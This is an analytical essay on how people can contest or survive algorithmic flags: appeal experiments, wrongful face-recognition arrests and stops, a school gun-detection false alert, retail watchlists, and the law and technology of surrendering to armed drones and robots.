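Most experiments on appeals have asked people how fair a process seems, and the results are mixed. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment in which people contested unfavourable moderation decisions. None of the several appeal designs they tested made the process seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal, or made people feel they had more control over it. Many participants used their appeals to object to automation itself or to the platform's inconsistency.

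Atreja and colleagues point out that the scenarios in Vaccaro and colleagues' study were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The study shows that being able to write an appeal does not by itself reconcile people to losing, but it did not test how they would feel about a channel that sometimes worked.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that people thought a bank's loan procedure was fairer when customers could appeal. They asked 267 people to read about Kim, a fictional customer who had been refused a loan. Each person saw one of 24 versions, which differed in whether the bank explained its decision, whether an employee checked uncertain cases, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a house or a holiday. The option to appeal accounted for about 14% of the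 variation in fairness ratings that the other factors had not explained. The employee's checks made no detectable difference.

Participants still thought Kim had little say. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's ability to express a view at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on its form. They rated Kim's influence on the outcome below −1 in every version. One possible reason for the contrast with the Facebook experiment is that participants read that Kim could appeal but never saw the appeal fail.

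In one form of appeal, Kim could object and supply new information, and the same system would reconsider. In the other, a different person would make a new decision from the information already on file. Yurrita and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how fair the procedure seemed. The difference would matter a lot to Ana, though, because the first form would let her send her payslips, while the second would give a new reviewer the same wrong wages.

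Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between reviews of an algorithmic decision that differed in who carried them out, how, and how long they took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. They also tended to consider a review fair if it seemed likely to produce a favourable result, so it is hard to tell how much of their preference was about the process.

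In Vaccaro (2021), *Contestability For Content Moderation*, people from communities that had experienced problems with moderation designed their own improvements. They asked for representation, better communication and more compassion. These requests are reasonable, but an operator could communicate better and show more compassion without reversing any more decisions.

For *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 others a scenario in which a city looked for illegal holiday lets. Participants thought a person working with software was more able and more benevolent than software alone. Whether the software followed fixed rules or estimated probabilities had no clear effect, and neither did whether it used public data.

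In the most informative recent experiment, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, 2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. They randomly varied who made the decision, how often the system rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether applicants received an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal to a person or the assurance of an independent bias audit.

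People were about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system if it offered an appeal, 13 points if it offered an opt-out and 7 points if it offered an audit. Involving a person in the original decision increased that likelihood by 27 points, about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

Wang and colleagues found that people valued an appeal almost equally whether wrongful rejections were rare or common, and could rule out a change of more than 3 points in either direction. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value them more when mistakes are more common. On the simplest version of that theory, an appeal's value would rise from about 8 points at the lowest error rate to about 23 at the highest, where there are three times as many wrongful rejections to fix.

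They take this as evidence that people value procedure partly for its own sake. That seems likely, but the participants knew only that an appeal existed, not how well it worked. Some may have doubted that it would correct anything, and others may have liked the idea of an appeal without working out how much it would help. The choices between systems were also hypothetical, and a person who has just lost a job offer to a mistake might care much more about whether the appeal succeeds.

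### Feeling fairly treated and getting the right result

None of the fairness experiments measured whether an appeal led to the correct decision, and people's impressions are a poor substitute. American Facebook users judge a moderation decision's legitimacy more by whether they agree with it than by whether an algorithm, paid contractors, experts or a jury of users made it. An operator that surveyed only successful appellants would get high ratings, but if it surveyed all appellants, its ratings would fall whenever more scammers appealed and rightly lost.

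The operator therefore has to compare people who got the same result. It can ask those who lost whether they understood the reason and felt that someone had considered their evidence. Reviewers who don't know the outcomes can also judge a sample of the cases to estimate how many of the people who lost should have won.

Atreja and colleagues came close to the ideal experiment by studying real bans on Reddit, but they did not ask appellants how fair the process felt or have independent reviewers check which bans were mistaken. Doing both would show whether a change such as a text box, a faster answer or a human reviewer corrects more errors, makes people feel better about the errors that remain, or both. A change that only makes people feel better could do harm, because wronged people might be less likely to take their case to an outside body.

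## What can a person do when a police tool flags them?

A driver caught by a speed camera can appeal because there is a decision to reverse. She gets a notice giving the time and place of the offence, and can refuse to pay and put her case to a court. A face match or a gun alert only sends officers to somebody, who is confronted by them before learning that software was involved. If the officers leave ten minutes later, there is no ruling to overturn. Rights against solely automated decisions seldom help, because an officer chooses whether to act on the alert. The person has to rely on the checks the police make before they act, whatever she can show them on the spot, and a complaint afterwards.

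### Face matches in investigations

A detective who has a picture of a suspect, often a still from a security camera, can ask an examiner to compare it with a database of photographs using face recognition software. The software turns each face into a set of numbers and returns the faces whose numbers are closest to the suspect's. If the culprit isn't in the database, the software can still return similar faces, all belonging to other people.

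Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a facial recognition search, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. According to Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit*, they arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. A security contractor had picked him out of a photo lineup, but she had only watched the shop's video and had never seen the thief in person.

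The *Facial Recognition* page of the ACLU of Michigan, the civil liberties group that represented Williams, describes lineups based only on a face match as rigged. The software picks somebody because he resembles the culprit, so a witness asked to find the culprit will tend to pick him too. The police then seem to have two pieces of evidence, but both rest on the same resemblance.

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). The settlement's rules on evidence, attached to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), may matter more to other people. Detroit police may no longer hold a lineup based only on a face match, or arrest someone based only on a match and a lineup. They need other reliable evidence, such as DNA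 or phone records. They may run searches only for violent crimes and the most serious home break-ins, which rules out shop thefts like the one in Williams's case. Two examiners and a supervisor must agree on a match, and two commanders must approve any resulting arrest.

The examiner also has to record what made the picture unreliable, such as poor light, and how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. That number could help a defence lawyer. If the database holds eight photographs of a man and the software picked out only one, he may resemble the culprit only in that picture.

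None of this gives the flagged person a say before the arrest, and even afterwards they get the information indirectly. If charges follow, police must send the examiner's report to the county prosecutor. They also had to audit arrests going back to 2017 and tell the prosecutor about any that rested only on a match, or on a match and a lineup. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that defence lawyers must also be told about the use of face recognition. But the agreement binds the city and its police, so an accused person depends on the prosecutor to pass the information on. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

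Detroit's later cases suggest that requiring other evidence is more useful than requiring extra sign-offs. Having more people check a resemblance does little good when the person really does look like the suspect. The police told Michigan Public that after arresting Williams they had adopted a policy with three independent sign-offs. In February 2023 they still arrested a woman, eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with.

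The Detroit rules do not apply to New York's police, who arrested another man, Trevis Williams, in April 2025 after a face search and a photo lineup. The victim had described someone about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter than Williams, and Williams's phone location data put him miles away at the time of the crime. Detectives could have checked both before arresting him.

A 2024 Maryland law requires additional, independently obtained evidence. The ACLU of Maryland has urged the state police not to count a lineup as such evidence, for the same reason as in Detroit.

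An arrest can also lead to a later false match, because police usually photograph the people they arrest. The Canary reports that British police wrongly matched a man named Alvi to a suspect using a custody photograph taken four years earlier. People in Britain whose charges were dropped, or whom a court found not guilty, can apply to have their custody photograph deleted, according to Big Brother Watch's *A guide to facial recognition at protests* (2023). Applying for deletion is one of the few steps a person can take before the software makes a mistake, but it doesn't help anyone with a conviction.

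### Live face recognition on British streets

Police use live face recognition to look for people they already want to find, not to identify someone from a picture of a crime. At least 13 British forces have used it, according to the government guide *Police use of facial recognition*, and use by London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) is the best documented.

The High Court (2026) described the procedure in a ruling on the Met's facial recognition policy. Officers compile a watchlist for each deployment, which can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, people under court orders and missing people. Cameras scan everyone who walks through a marked zone, and the software scores each face for its similarity to those on the list. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts nearby officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to approach the person. The software immediately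 deletes the face data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert, and the police delete the watchlist within 24 hours.

The Met's alerts are far more reliable than the invented bank's flags, most of which were on honest payments. From January to early September 2024, the Met had one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of its alerts were false. It had already raised the alert threshold, and it then raised the standard for putting someone on a watchlist. Between 1 January and 10 October 2025, it recorded 12 false alerts. Officers caught four of these errors themselves and let the people pass without approaching them.

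Each name the police add to a watchlist slightly raises the risk of a false match for everybody who walks past. In tests in 2023, at a lower threshold than the Met uses now, a list of 10,000 people produced a false match for about one passer-by in 6,000, and a list of 1,000 for about one in 60,000. The Met scanned 4.2 million faces in 2025, according to *Facial recognition fight*, a page by Big Brother Watch, a British group that campaigns against the technology. At the test rates, that would mean about 700 false matches with the long list and 70 with the short one.

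In Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025), the group's policy officer says that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in the Met's latest annual figures were Black. The court's figures imply that there were no more than 12 such people. That is too few to tell whether the software, the choice of locations or the make-up of the watchlists caused the disparity, so the force should keep counting wrongful flags. The Met told the court that the 2023 tests had found no significant difference by race.

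### Turning away, and getting off the list

People can opt out of live face recognition only by staying out of the cameras' view. Under its own policy, the Met should announce deployments on its website in advance, unless the case is urgent or notice would reveal intelligence, and must put signs outside the scanned zone. Guidance from the College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, calls for signs that leave people time to turn away. Blind people may not see the signs, and the British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026), written for a trial at railway stations, leaves announcements for them to be discussed station by station, partly out of concern that announcements could make people think the whole station was under surveillance.

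Avoiding a facial recognition camera can itself attract police attention. Big Brother Watch's guide says that people may cover their faces or avoid the scanning zone, and that officers may ask why but cannot make anyone walk through it. During a 2019 trial in Romford, officers stopped a man who had pulled his jumper over his chin and fined him £90 for disorderly behaviour. The Independent's *Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera* reports that the Met had announced that declining to be scanned would not necessarily look suspicious. The force said that officers already thought he was acting suspiciously and that he then became aggressive, according to *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial* (Thompson, 2019).

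Whichever account is right, an opt-out that leads to questioning is a poor one, and it could be worse at demonstrations. Police can order people to remove face coverings in an area that a senior officer has designated. In May 2026 the Met announced that it would use live face recognition in a protest operation for the first time, according to Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026). A protester might also have only one route to the march and so be unable to avoid the cameras. American air passengers who decline a face scan can usually show a document instead.

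Getting off a watchlist is harder than avoiding the cameras, because the police don't tell people they are on one. Someone who suspects they are listed can ask the Met's data office what the force holds about them, but the police may withhold anything that would prejudice an investigation. The Met deletes each list within a day, so the person has to get the underlying record corrected, such as one showing a warrant that a court has already withdrawn, or the next list may include them again.

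### Shaun Thompson's stop and his court case

Being removed from a list doesn't help a person who was never on it. Shaun Thompson volunteers with a group that patrols London's streets to keep young people out of crime. On 23 February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was wanted by a court for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

Officers asked Thompson to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. Big Brother Watch says the officers also checked him for scars and tattoos, and the stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he had shown them several documents. They let him go after looking up his brother's police record and confirming his identity from a passport photograph on his phone.

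Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, went to court to challenge the policy the Met had introduced in September 2024, after Thompson's stop. They argued that it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The High Court dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026 in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), finding that the policy's limits on purposes, places and watchlists left no room for arbitrary decisions. Thompson sought to appeal.

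Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute* points out that the judges considered the general policy and not the facts of Thompson's stop, so they didn't decide whether the officers treated him properly. He got more from his separate claim for damages, which the Met paid him to settle.

The lawsuit may also have improved the rules. After it began, the Met reviewed its policy and narrowed the groups it could list. Big Brother Watch says these no longer include victims of crime or associates of listed people, but according to the court, police can still look for a victim of serious crime when they have specific intelligence about where that person will be.

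Even with the money and the new policy, a camera could confuse Thompson with his brother again. The police could add a note to the brother's entry explaining that he has a close lookalike and how to tell them apart. They would have to keep some information about Thompson, who is innocent, so they should ask him first.

### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

Omnilert, an American company, sells software that scans security camera images for guns. In the schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, trained safety staff review each flagged image. According to The Baltimore Banner, they can either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, and nobody acts. Staff in the school building also receive the alerts, but only for their information.

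On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. He put the empty bag in his pocket, and the school's gun detection software mistook it for a gun. Griffin (2025), in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, reports Allen's account of what followed. Several officers pointed guns at him and shouted at him to get on the ground. He raised his hands and obeyed, and they handcuffed him, searched him and found the crisp bag.

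The human check worked, but police still came. According to the timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and community update* (2025), three officials, one of whom worked with the county police, had cancelled the 7:04 p.m. alert by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who also received the alert and cancellation messages, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who rang the local station because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23, looking for "a suspicious person with a weapon".

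That description leaves out that the report came from software and that trained staff had already dismissed it. The county police had in effect cleared Allen 17 minutes before they pointed guns at him.

Baltimore Sun (2025) reports that Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the system had responded as designed. That may be true of the software, but the wider design let people pass on a cancelled alert by phone. The school district chose to retrain staff. A more dependable fix would be to make the cancellation replace the original alert on every screen, and to give each alert a number that the police operator could look up before sending anyone. The principal's caution is understandable, because people could die if she ignored a real gun. With the number, she could still call, and the officers could find out what the reviewers had concluded.

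Allen himself could do very little. Raising his hands may have kept him from being shot, but he couldn't dispute the picture because he had never seen it.

### Shops that keep their own watchlists

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. According to Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Rite Aid built a database of people it thought likely to steal. When the software matched a customer to the list, it alerted employees by email or phone, and they were expected to act. According to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, the system made thousands of false matches, some with people the company had listed because of events thousands of miles away.

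The FTC brought its case against Rite Aid in December 2023, and a court approved the agreed order two months later. The order banned Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. If the company uses any similar system based on physical features, it must tell people when it adds them to a database and when it acts against them because of an alert. It must also investigate complaints and answer them in writing. A wrongly listed customer would then learn of the entry before an employee confronted them, whereas British police do not give this notice to people on their watchlists. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a model for other companies.

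British shoppers have no such notice to rely on. *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, describes two people who had trouble with the system of a company called Facewatch. Warren Rajah had to leave a London supermarket without his shopping after staff approached him over an alert about somebody else. To find out that he wasn't on a list, he had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph of his face. Byron Long, aged 66, was on a list, and a Cardiff shop accused him of stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had bought and paid for a £7 packet of cat treats.

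A more accurate camera would not have helped either man, because employees approached the wrong customer in Rajah's case and recorded a theft that had not happened in Long's. Facewatch and the shops blamed human error, and the men received apologies and offers of vouchers worth £75 and £25. A shop could prevent errors like Long's by having a second employee watch the security video before adding anyone to the watchlist, since the video in his case showed him paying.

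Being listed may soon have more serious consequences. Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026) reports that Facewatch is introducing software that can pass people's photographs to the police without their knowledge. If a shop's unverified accusation can lead to a police visit, the listed person needs at least the notice that the FTC's order required.

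### The police case

The police can point to good results. In *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, Jacques (2025) reports 962 arrests from the Met's live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Of the more than 1,400 people arrested in all, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. In May 2026 Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the work, told a reporter that the cameras had picked out a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl (The Star, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). With 12 false alerts in about nine months, the harm to innocent people looks small by comparison. But the figures don't show how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway, or what the same officers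 could have achieved with other work.

Officers also decide what to do about each alert. The Met's policy says that an alert should not by itself be grounds for an arrest, search or detention, and that officers should make further enquiries first. However, when the earlier policy was in force, officers threatened Thompson with arrest. Guariglia (2025) argues in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous even if it is accurate. No re-check or complaint procedure would answer this objection, which is mainly to surveillance itself.

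Secrecy is the strongest reason for limiting channels. If the police wrote to tell a murder suspect that he was on a watchlist, he could flee. A detective who rang a suspect to ask where he had been on a certain night might also give him time to destroy evidence. These risks vary, though. A person under a court order already knows about it, and the court could tell them when it makes the order that police cameras may look for them. The police also have more time to ask questions about a months-old shop theft than about a killing last night. Shops have less need for secrecy, because a shoplifter who learns they are on a watchlist and stays away has done what the shop wanted.

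### What could work during a stop, and afterwards

An officer who stops someone because of an alert should tell them so. If Thompson had known a camera had matched him to a wanted man, he could have guessed that the man was his brother. Officers need not name the person they are looking for, because doing so would tip off the brother if the two were on good terms.

The second step is to check again, using something other than the face. The Metropolitan Police is starting a six-month trial in which officers run a face search on a person in front of them. A clear close-up should rule out errors caused by shadow or a bad angle, but it would help much less if the person is the wanted man's brother, because the new picture would resemble the wanted man too. A fingerprint would settle most cases, but an innocent person has good reason to refuse one unless the police guarantee to delete it at once.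 Officers could instead check documents, a date of birth or a distinguishing mark on the listed person's record.

More accurate software makes it harder for a wrongly flagged person to be believed. Officers whose alerts are right about 98 times in 100 will expect a denial to be a lie, and a wanted person would deny it too. Officers therefore need instructions about which evidence is enough to clear someone. It would also help to require them to release the person after a set time, perhaps ten minutes, unless they have found other grounds to hold them. The British Transport Police's policy already says that refusing to give a name is not a crime in itself.

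These steps assume that the officers are calm enough to talk. When they arrive with guns drawn, as they did for Allen, the person can only surrender and hope the officers notice. A police robot able to use force would also have to recognize a surrender. In such cases, someone has to re-check the flag before the officers arrive.

Deleting data quickly protects people's privacy, but it can also destroy evidence they need for a complaint. The British Transport Police delete data from an alert within 24 hours and camera footage within 31 days, unless they need it for purposes such as a complaint. Someone who takes six weeks to find a lawyer may have lost the best evidence of the stop by then. Officers could hand over a slip with the time, the place, a reference number and the result of the check, and ask whether the person wants the data deleted now or kept for a complaint. Someone wrongly flagged,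 as Thompson was, could then keep proof of the camera's mistake.

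## How can a person surrender to an armed drone or robot?

When Taki Allen raised his hands outside his school, the officers aiming at him could see him do it, search him and let him go. When a soldier raises his hands to a drone, there may be nobody watching through its camera, and the nearest person who could take him prisoner may be several kilometres away.

### The law of surrender

The main rule is in Articles 40 and 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that extends the Geneva Conventions. Article 40 forbids an army to order that there be no survivors. Article 41 forbids it to attack anyone whom it recognises, or should recognise, as hors de combat (out of the fight). This includes a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided that he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. According to *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international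 humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023), customary law makes the same rule binding in civil wars, and the statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to kill a soldier who has surrendered.

Neither article lists the signals that count as surrender. Laying down weapons and raising the hands counts in many military manuals. A white flag is less clear, because it is traditionally a request for talks. During the Falklands War, enemy fire killed a British lieutenant and two soldiers as they walked towards a white flag at Goose Green. The Argentines who fired may not have known that others had raised it.

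In 2018 the legal scholar Russell Buchan proposed three questions for deciding whether a surrender is effective. Has the person done something that clearly shows they have stopped fighting? Could the other side reasonably notice and respond to it in the circumstances? Has the person submitted unconditionally to the captor's authority? Jasutis and colleagues recommend training soldiers to apply this test.

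### Applying the test to a drone

Surrender requires a positive act, so a soldier who only hides or runs from a drone has not surrendered. Shouting is useless if the drone has no microphone. His clearest signal is probably to drop his rifle, step into the open and raise both hands. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a soldier taken by surprise may surrender by raising his arms while still carrying a weapon. Drones often take people by surprise, so an operator or program that treats every visible rifle as proof of fighting will kill some people who have surrendered.

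Whether an attacker could notice a surrender depends on who is watching. During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter reported that two insurgents wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that people cannot surrender to aircraft, and the crew killed the insurgents. Jasutis and colleagues agree with the scholar Adam Roberts that this advice was "dogmatic and wrong". The crew had plainly noticed the surrender, and a drone operator watching live video often could too.

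If the drone chooses its own targets and nobody is watching, an army could argue that it had no way to notice a surrender. Accepting that argument would reward the army for not looking. Jasutis and colleagues suggest that commanders may have to use equipment they already have, such as night-vision goggles, to check for surrender, unless this compromises the mission. Having a person watch the drone's video feed seems a comparable precaution. The case for requiring this is weaker where jamming has cut the link, although the commander usually knows about the jamming before launch.

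Submission to a captor is the hardest part of surrender to apply when no captor is nearby. The American law of war manual says that surrender takes effect only if the other side can feasibly accept it. Jasutis and colleagues argue that Article 41 contains no such condition. They also cite a manual on air warfare that requires a unit to release prisoners unharmed if it cannot escort them. On this view, a soldier who stands with his hands up and obeys whatever signals the drone can give has done enough to surrender, even if nobody comes to capture him.

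Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023), by two American military law teachers, reaches a similar conclusion without rejecting the feasibility condition. It compares the drone's operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners back. The drone doesn't need to be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed medic. But if following a drone already counts as capture, the operator's army owes the prisoner food, shelter and medical care while he is still far from its lines. The army must also stop its other units from shooting him on the way, which could be the most urgent problem when many drone crews work over the same field.

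If no one can collect a soldier who surrenders to a drone, the drone eventually has to leave him. Sparrow (2015) argues in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* that if no unit was nearby to take him prisoner, the soldier would be within his rights to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time. The danger is that armies would then come to see every surrender to a drone as a trick. An army can reduce this risk by using drones to lead surrendering soldiers to its troops, as Ukraine does.

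### Surrender to drones and robots in Ukraine

Ukraine's "I Want to Live" programme lets Russian soldiers arrange their surrender in advance by phone or online. The soldier goes to an assigned place and waits for a small drone. When it appears, he looks at it and raises his hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, and he follows it to Ukrainian soldiers. If he loses sight of the drone, he must wait for another.

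The arrangement meets most of Buchan's test before the drone takes off. The operator expects a particular person at a particular place, and the soldier knows which signals to use. When an attack drone finds a soldier in a trench, the soldier has none of these advantages and may have only seconds to act.

The programme's spokesman said it had received more than 4,000 requests to surrender by January 2023, according to Jasutis and colleagues. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 1.2 million inquiries through all its channels, but these can include questions from relatives or curious strangers. When Articles of War examined the programme in February 2023, the ministry had published video of one soldier surrendering to a drone, and the total number of such surrenders was unclear.

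Soldiers had surrendered to unmanned aircraft before. In 1991, Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island, near Kuwait City, signalled their surrender to an American Pioneer drone that was assessing damage from naval guns. Ground troops later landed and captured them. A person was flying the Pioneer, as Ukrainian operators fly the drones in "I Want to Live".

Ground robots have since taken part in captures. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade reported what it called the first capture of Russian soldiers without using infantry. Its crews attacked a dugout in the Kharkiv region with flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives. As another robot approached, the survivors held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and a drone led them to Ukrainian lines. Footage released in January 2026 showed three Russian soldiers surrendering to a ground robot armed with a machine gun. In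 April President Zelensky said Ukraine had taken a position with drones and ground robots alone, and that the Russians there had surrendered.

People controlled the machines remotely in the 2025 capture, and there is no sign that a robot decided by itself whether to shoot in the 2026 captures. A ground robot has an advantage over a small flying drone because it can wait for hours, as long as its battery lasts, and keep a weapon pointed at a prisoner until somebody arrives.

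Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, published *Guidelines & Key Issues* for Ukrainian forces. Under paragraph 7.4, crews should, where feasible, use the unmanned system to send the enemy soldier instructions for a safe surrender. They must also make every effort to avoid attacking someone who has expressed an intention to surrender. Elsewhere, the guidelines tell crews to suspend an attack when they doubt that the target is a military one, and to keep the video and the control commands.

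These are sensible instructions, and the recordings could be important evidence if a crew kills someone who had their hands up. But the guidelines are recommendations, and they do not specify which gestures to accept or what to do when nobody can reach a surrendering soldier to take them prisoner. They also recommend that forces keep the choice of target and the timing of the attack under meaningful human control. If forces followed that advice, people would still be the ones recognising surrender in most cases.

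### Can a machine recognise surrender?

The philosopher Sparrow argued in 2015 that machines might be unable to recognise surrender reliably for decades. He gave three reasons. Computers struggled to interpret camera images, especially through smoke or in bad light. The signs of surrender vary between countries and kinds of unit, so a machine has to work out what a person intends. It also has to judge whether that intention is genuine, because some people pretend to surrender.

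Computer vision has improved a lot since then, and software can now track a person's arms and legs in ordinary video. That weakens Sparrow's argument about perception more than the other two. The Russians with the cardboard sign had no agreed signal for surrendering to a robot, so they improvised one that any human operator who could read it would understand. A program trained only to look for raised hands would have missed it. Current AI models can read a sign in a photograph, but a cheap attack drone may not carry a computer able to run such a model.

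A system that is good at finding soldiers can still miss the context that shows one is surrendering. Sparrow suggests that a machine might identify enemy troops by looking for body heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. A man who had just dropped his rifle at his feet would still fit that description.

Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that critics such as Sparrow ask for more than the law does. Article 41 requires the surrendering soldier to express his intention clearly, so the attacker does not have to guess it. Wood says that patterns such as laying down arms and raising hands "can be reliably recognized by machines", and that some systems already recognize them.

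The legal part of this reply is strong, but the factual part rests on a footnote citing two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, which Wood says "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. The footnote gives no error rate. Recognising surrender is also easier for a sentry gun than for a drone, because the gun watches the same strip of ground from a fixed position. His evidence therefore shows that some machines are said to recognise some signs of surrender, but it does not establish that they do so reliably on a battlefield.

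Wood argues more broadly that critics often condemn a weapon in the abstract, although the law judges individual attacks. Navies have used automatic guns against incoming missiles for decades, and a bomb cannot recognise a surrender. A pilot is less able than an infantryman to see who is wounded, and the law judges each by the information reasonably available to them. Wood concludes that a machine with poor perception may be lawful in some places and unlawful in others.

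Wood illustrates this with an imaginary headquarters that holds enemy soldiers and up to ten civilians. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, some because it mistook their mops or telephones for guns. He argues that the commander should prefer the drone, and he is plainly right about civilian deaths.

The example works less well for surrender. The drone is expected to kill every soldier because it recognises their uniforms, which look the same after a soldier surrenders. A bomb gives the people inside no time to surrender, but a drone moving from room to room does, so it must respect any surrender. Wood accepts in another footnote that an autonomous weapon guaranteed to kill all enemy combatants would breach Article 40. He concludes that such weapons arguably need some minimal way to recognise people who are hors de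 combat, or limits on their use that make this unnecessary.

The two are therefore closer than they first appear. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons could be acceptable against submarines or tanks, whose crews surrender in fairly distinctive ways. A tank crew usually turns the gun backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. He also distinguishes weapons on a "tight leash", which strike soon after a person has checked the target, from weapons on a "long leash", which may search for hours. If a ship surrenders while a torpedo is on its way, Sparrow calls the sinking a tragedy but not a war crime.

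The longer a weapon hunts after launch, the more reliably it may need to recognise surrender, because more of its targets may have surrendered by the time it reaches them. If *u* is the share of targets that have surrendered by then, and *m* is the share of those surrenders the weapon misses, the share of its attacks that would fall on people who have surrendered is roughly *u* × *m*, as long as *u* is small. If one target in 1,000 surrenders in the minute after launch, a weapon that recognises no surrenders would make one such attack in 1,000. If a drone instead hunts for hours among a defeated unit in which one soldier in 20 has surrendered, it would have to recognise about 98% of surrenders to match that rate.

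Sparrow leaves open how well a machine must perform. It might have to match actual soldiers, match soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or come close to perfection. The first standard is the easiest to meet, but applying it requires knowing how often soldiers miss or ignore a surrender, and armies don't publish that.

### Posture, beacons and emblems

Software that recognises posture usually finds a person's joints in each video frame and then classifies how the joints move. In a 2018 test, Perera and colleagues filmed 13 hand and arm signals from a drone outdoors, and their software identified about 92% correctly. The people were cooperating, in good view and not under fire. If a weapon recognised surrender equally well, it would miss about 8 of every 100 soldiers who raised their hands.

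Recognising wounds is harder, because someone lying still may be unconscious, dead, asleep or hiding. Since 2023 the American defence research agency DARPA has run a competition in which drones and ground robots find casualties in staged disasters and assess their injuries from a distance. A weapon that misses an injury may kill someone the law protects, which is a worse error than a rescue robot sending a medic to someone unhurt. Detecting an injury also does not settle whether an attack is lawful, because a badly wounded soldier who keeps firing remains a lawful target.

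Sparrow considers a radio beacon that would send an internationally agreed surrender signal, so that the machine would not have to interpret posture. He finds this plausible for ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but doubts that every infantry soldier would carry a beacon and thinks it wildly implausible that insurgents would. Armies would also have to decide whether drones may attack people without beacons. If so, a soldier whose beacon is broken cannot surrender, and if not, drones still have to recognise raised hands.

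Radio jamming is common wherever armies use drones heavily, and it could block a surrender beacon's signal just when a soldier needs it. An army that worries about desertion also has little reason to give its soldiers a device for surrendering.

A cloth or panel visible in daylight, infrared and radar would need no battery, and jamming wouldn't affect it. The red cross is a precedent, since an annex to Additional Protocol I recommends painting its red part over black primer so that infrared instruments can pick it out. But the red cross protects medical staff and equipment, and a soldier who used it to surrender would be misusing it, so states would have to agree on a separate sign. That sign would be easy to copy, and the soldier's own side could see it too.

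Authentication could make a beacon harder to forge. Each beacon would hold a secret key. The drone would send a random number, the beacon would return it with a digital signature made with that key, and the drone would check the signature against a list of registered beacons. Because the number changes every time, an enemy could not replay an old signal. But this would only show that a genuine beacon answered, not whether there was a weapon beside it or whether the person who pressed the button meant to surrender.

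No army is known to have published a test of how well any of these methods handles surrender under combat conditions. A useful test would report both error rates separately for darkness, smoke, winter clothing, and wounded people who can raise only one arm.

### False surrender

A weapon can err by attacking someone who has surrendered or by sparing someone who is only pretending to. Pretending to surrender in order to kill is perfidy, a breach of the laws of war that exploits the enemy's respect for them. Jasutis and colleagues give several examples. In 2003 Iraqis who feigned surrender ambushed American marines, and in Mosul in 2017 Islamic State fighters feigned surrender to carry out suicide attacks. In Sri Lanka's civil war, the head of the army said the Tamil Tigers did this so often that few soldiers would risk taking a prisoner. Soldiers who later truly wanted to surrender suffered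 as a result.

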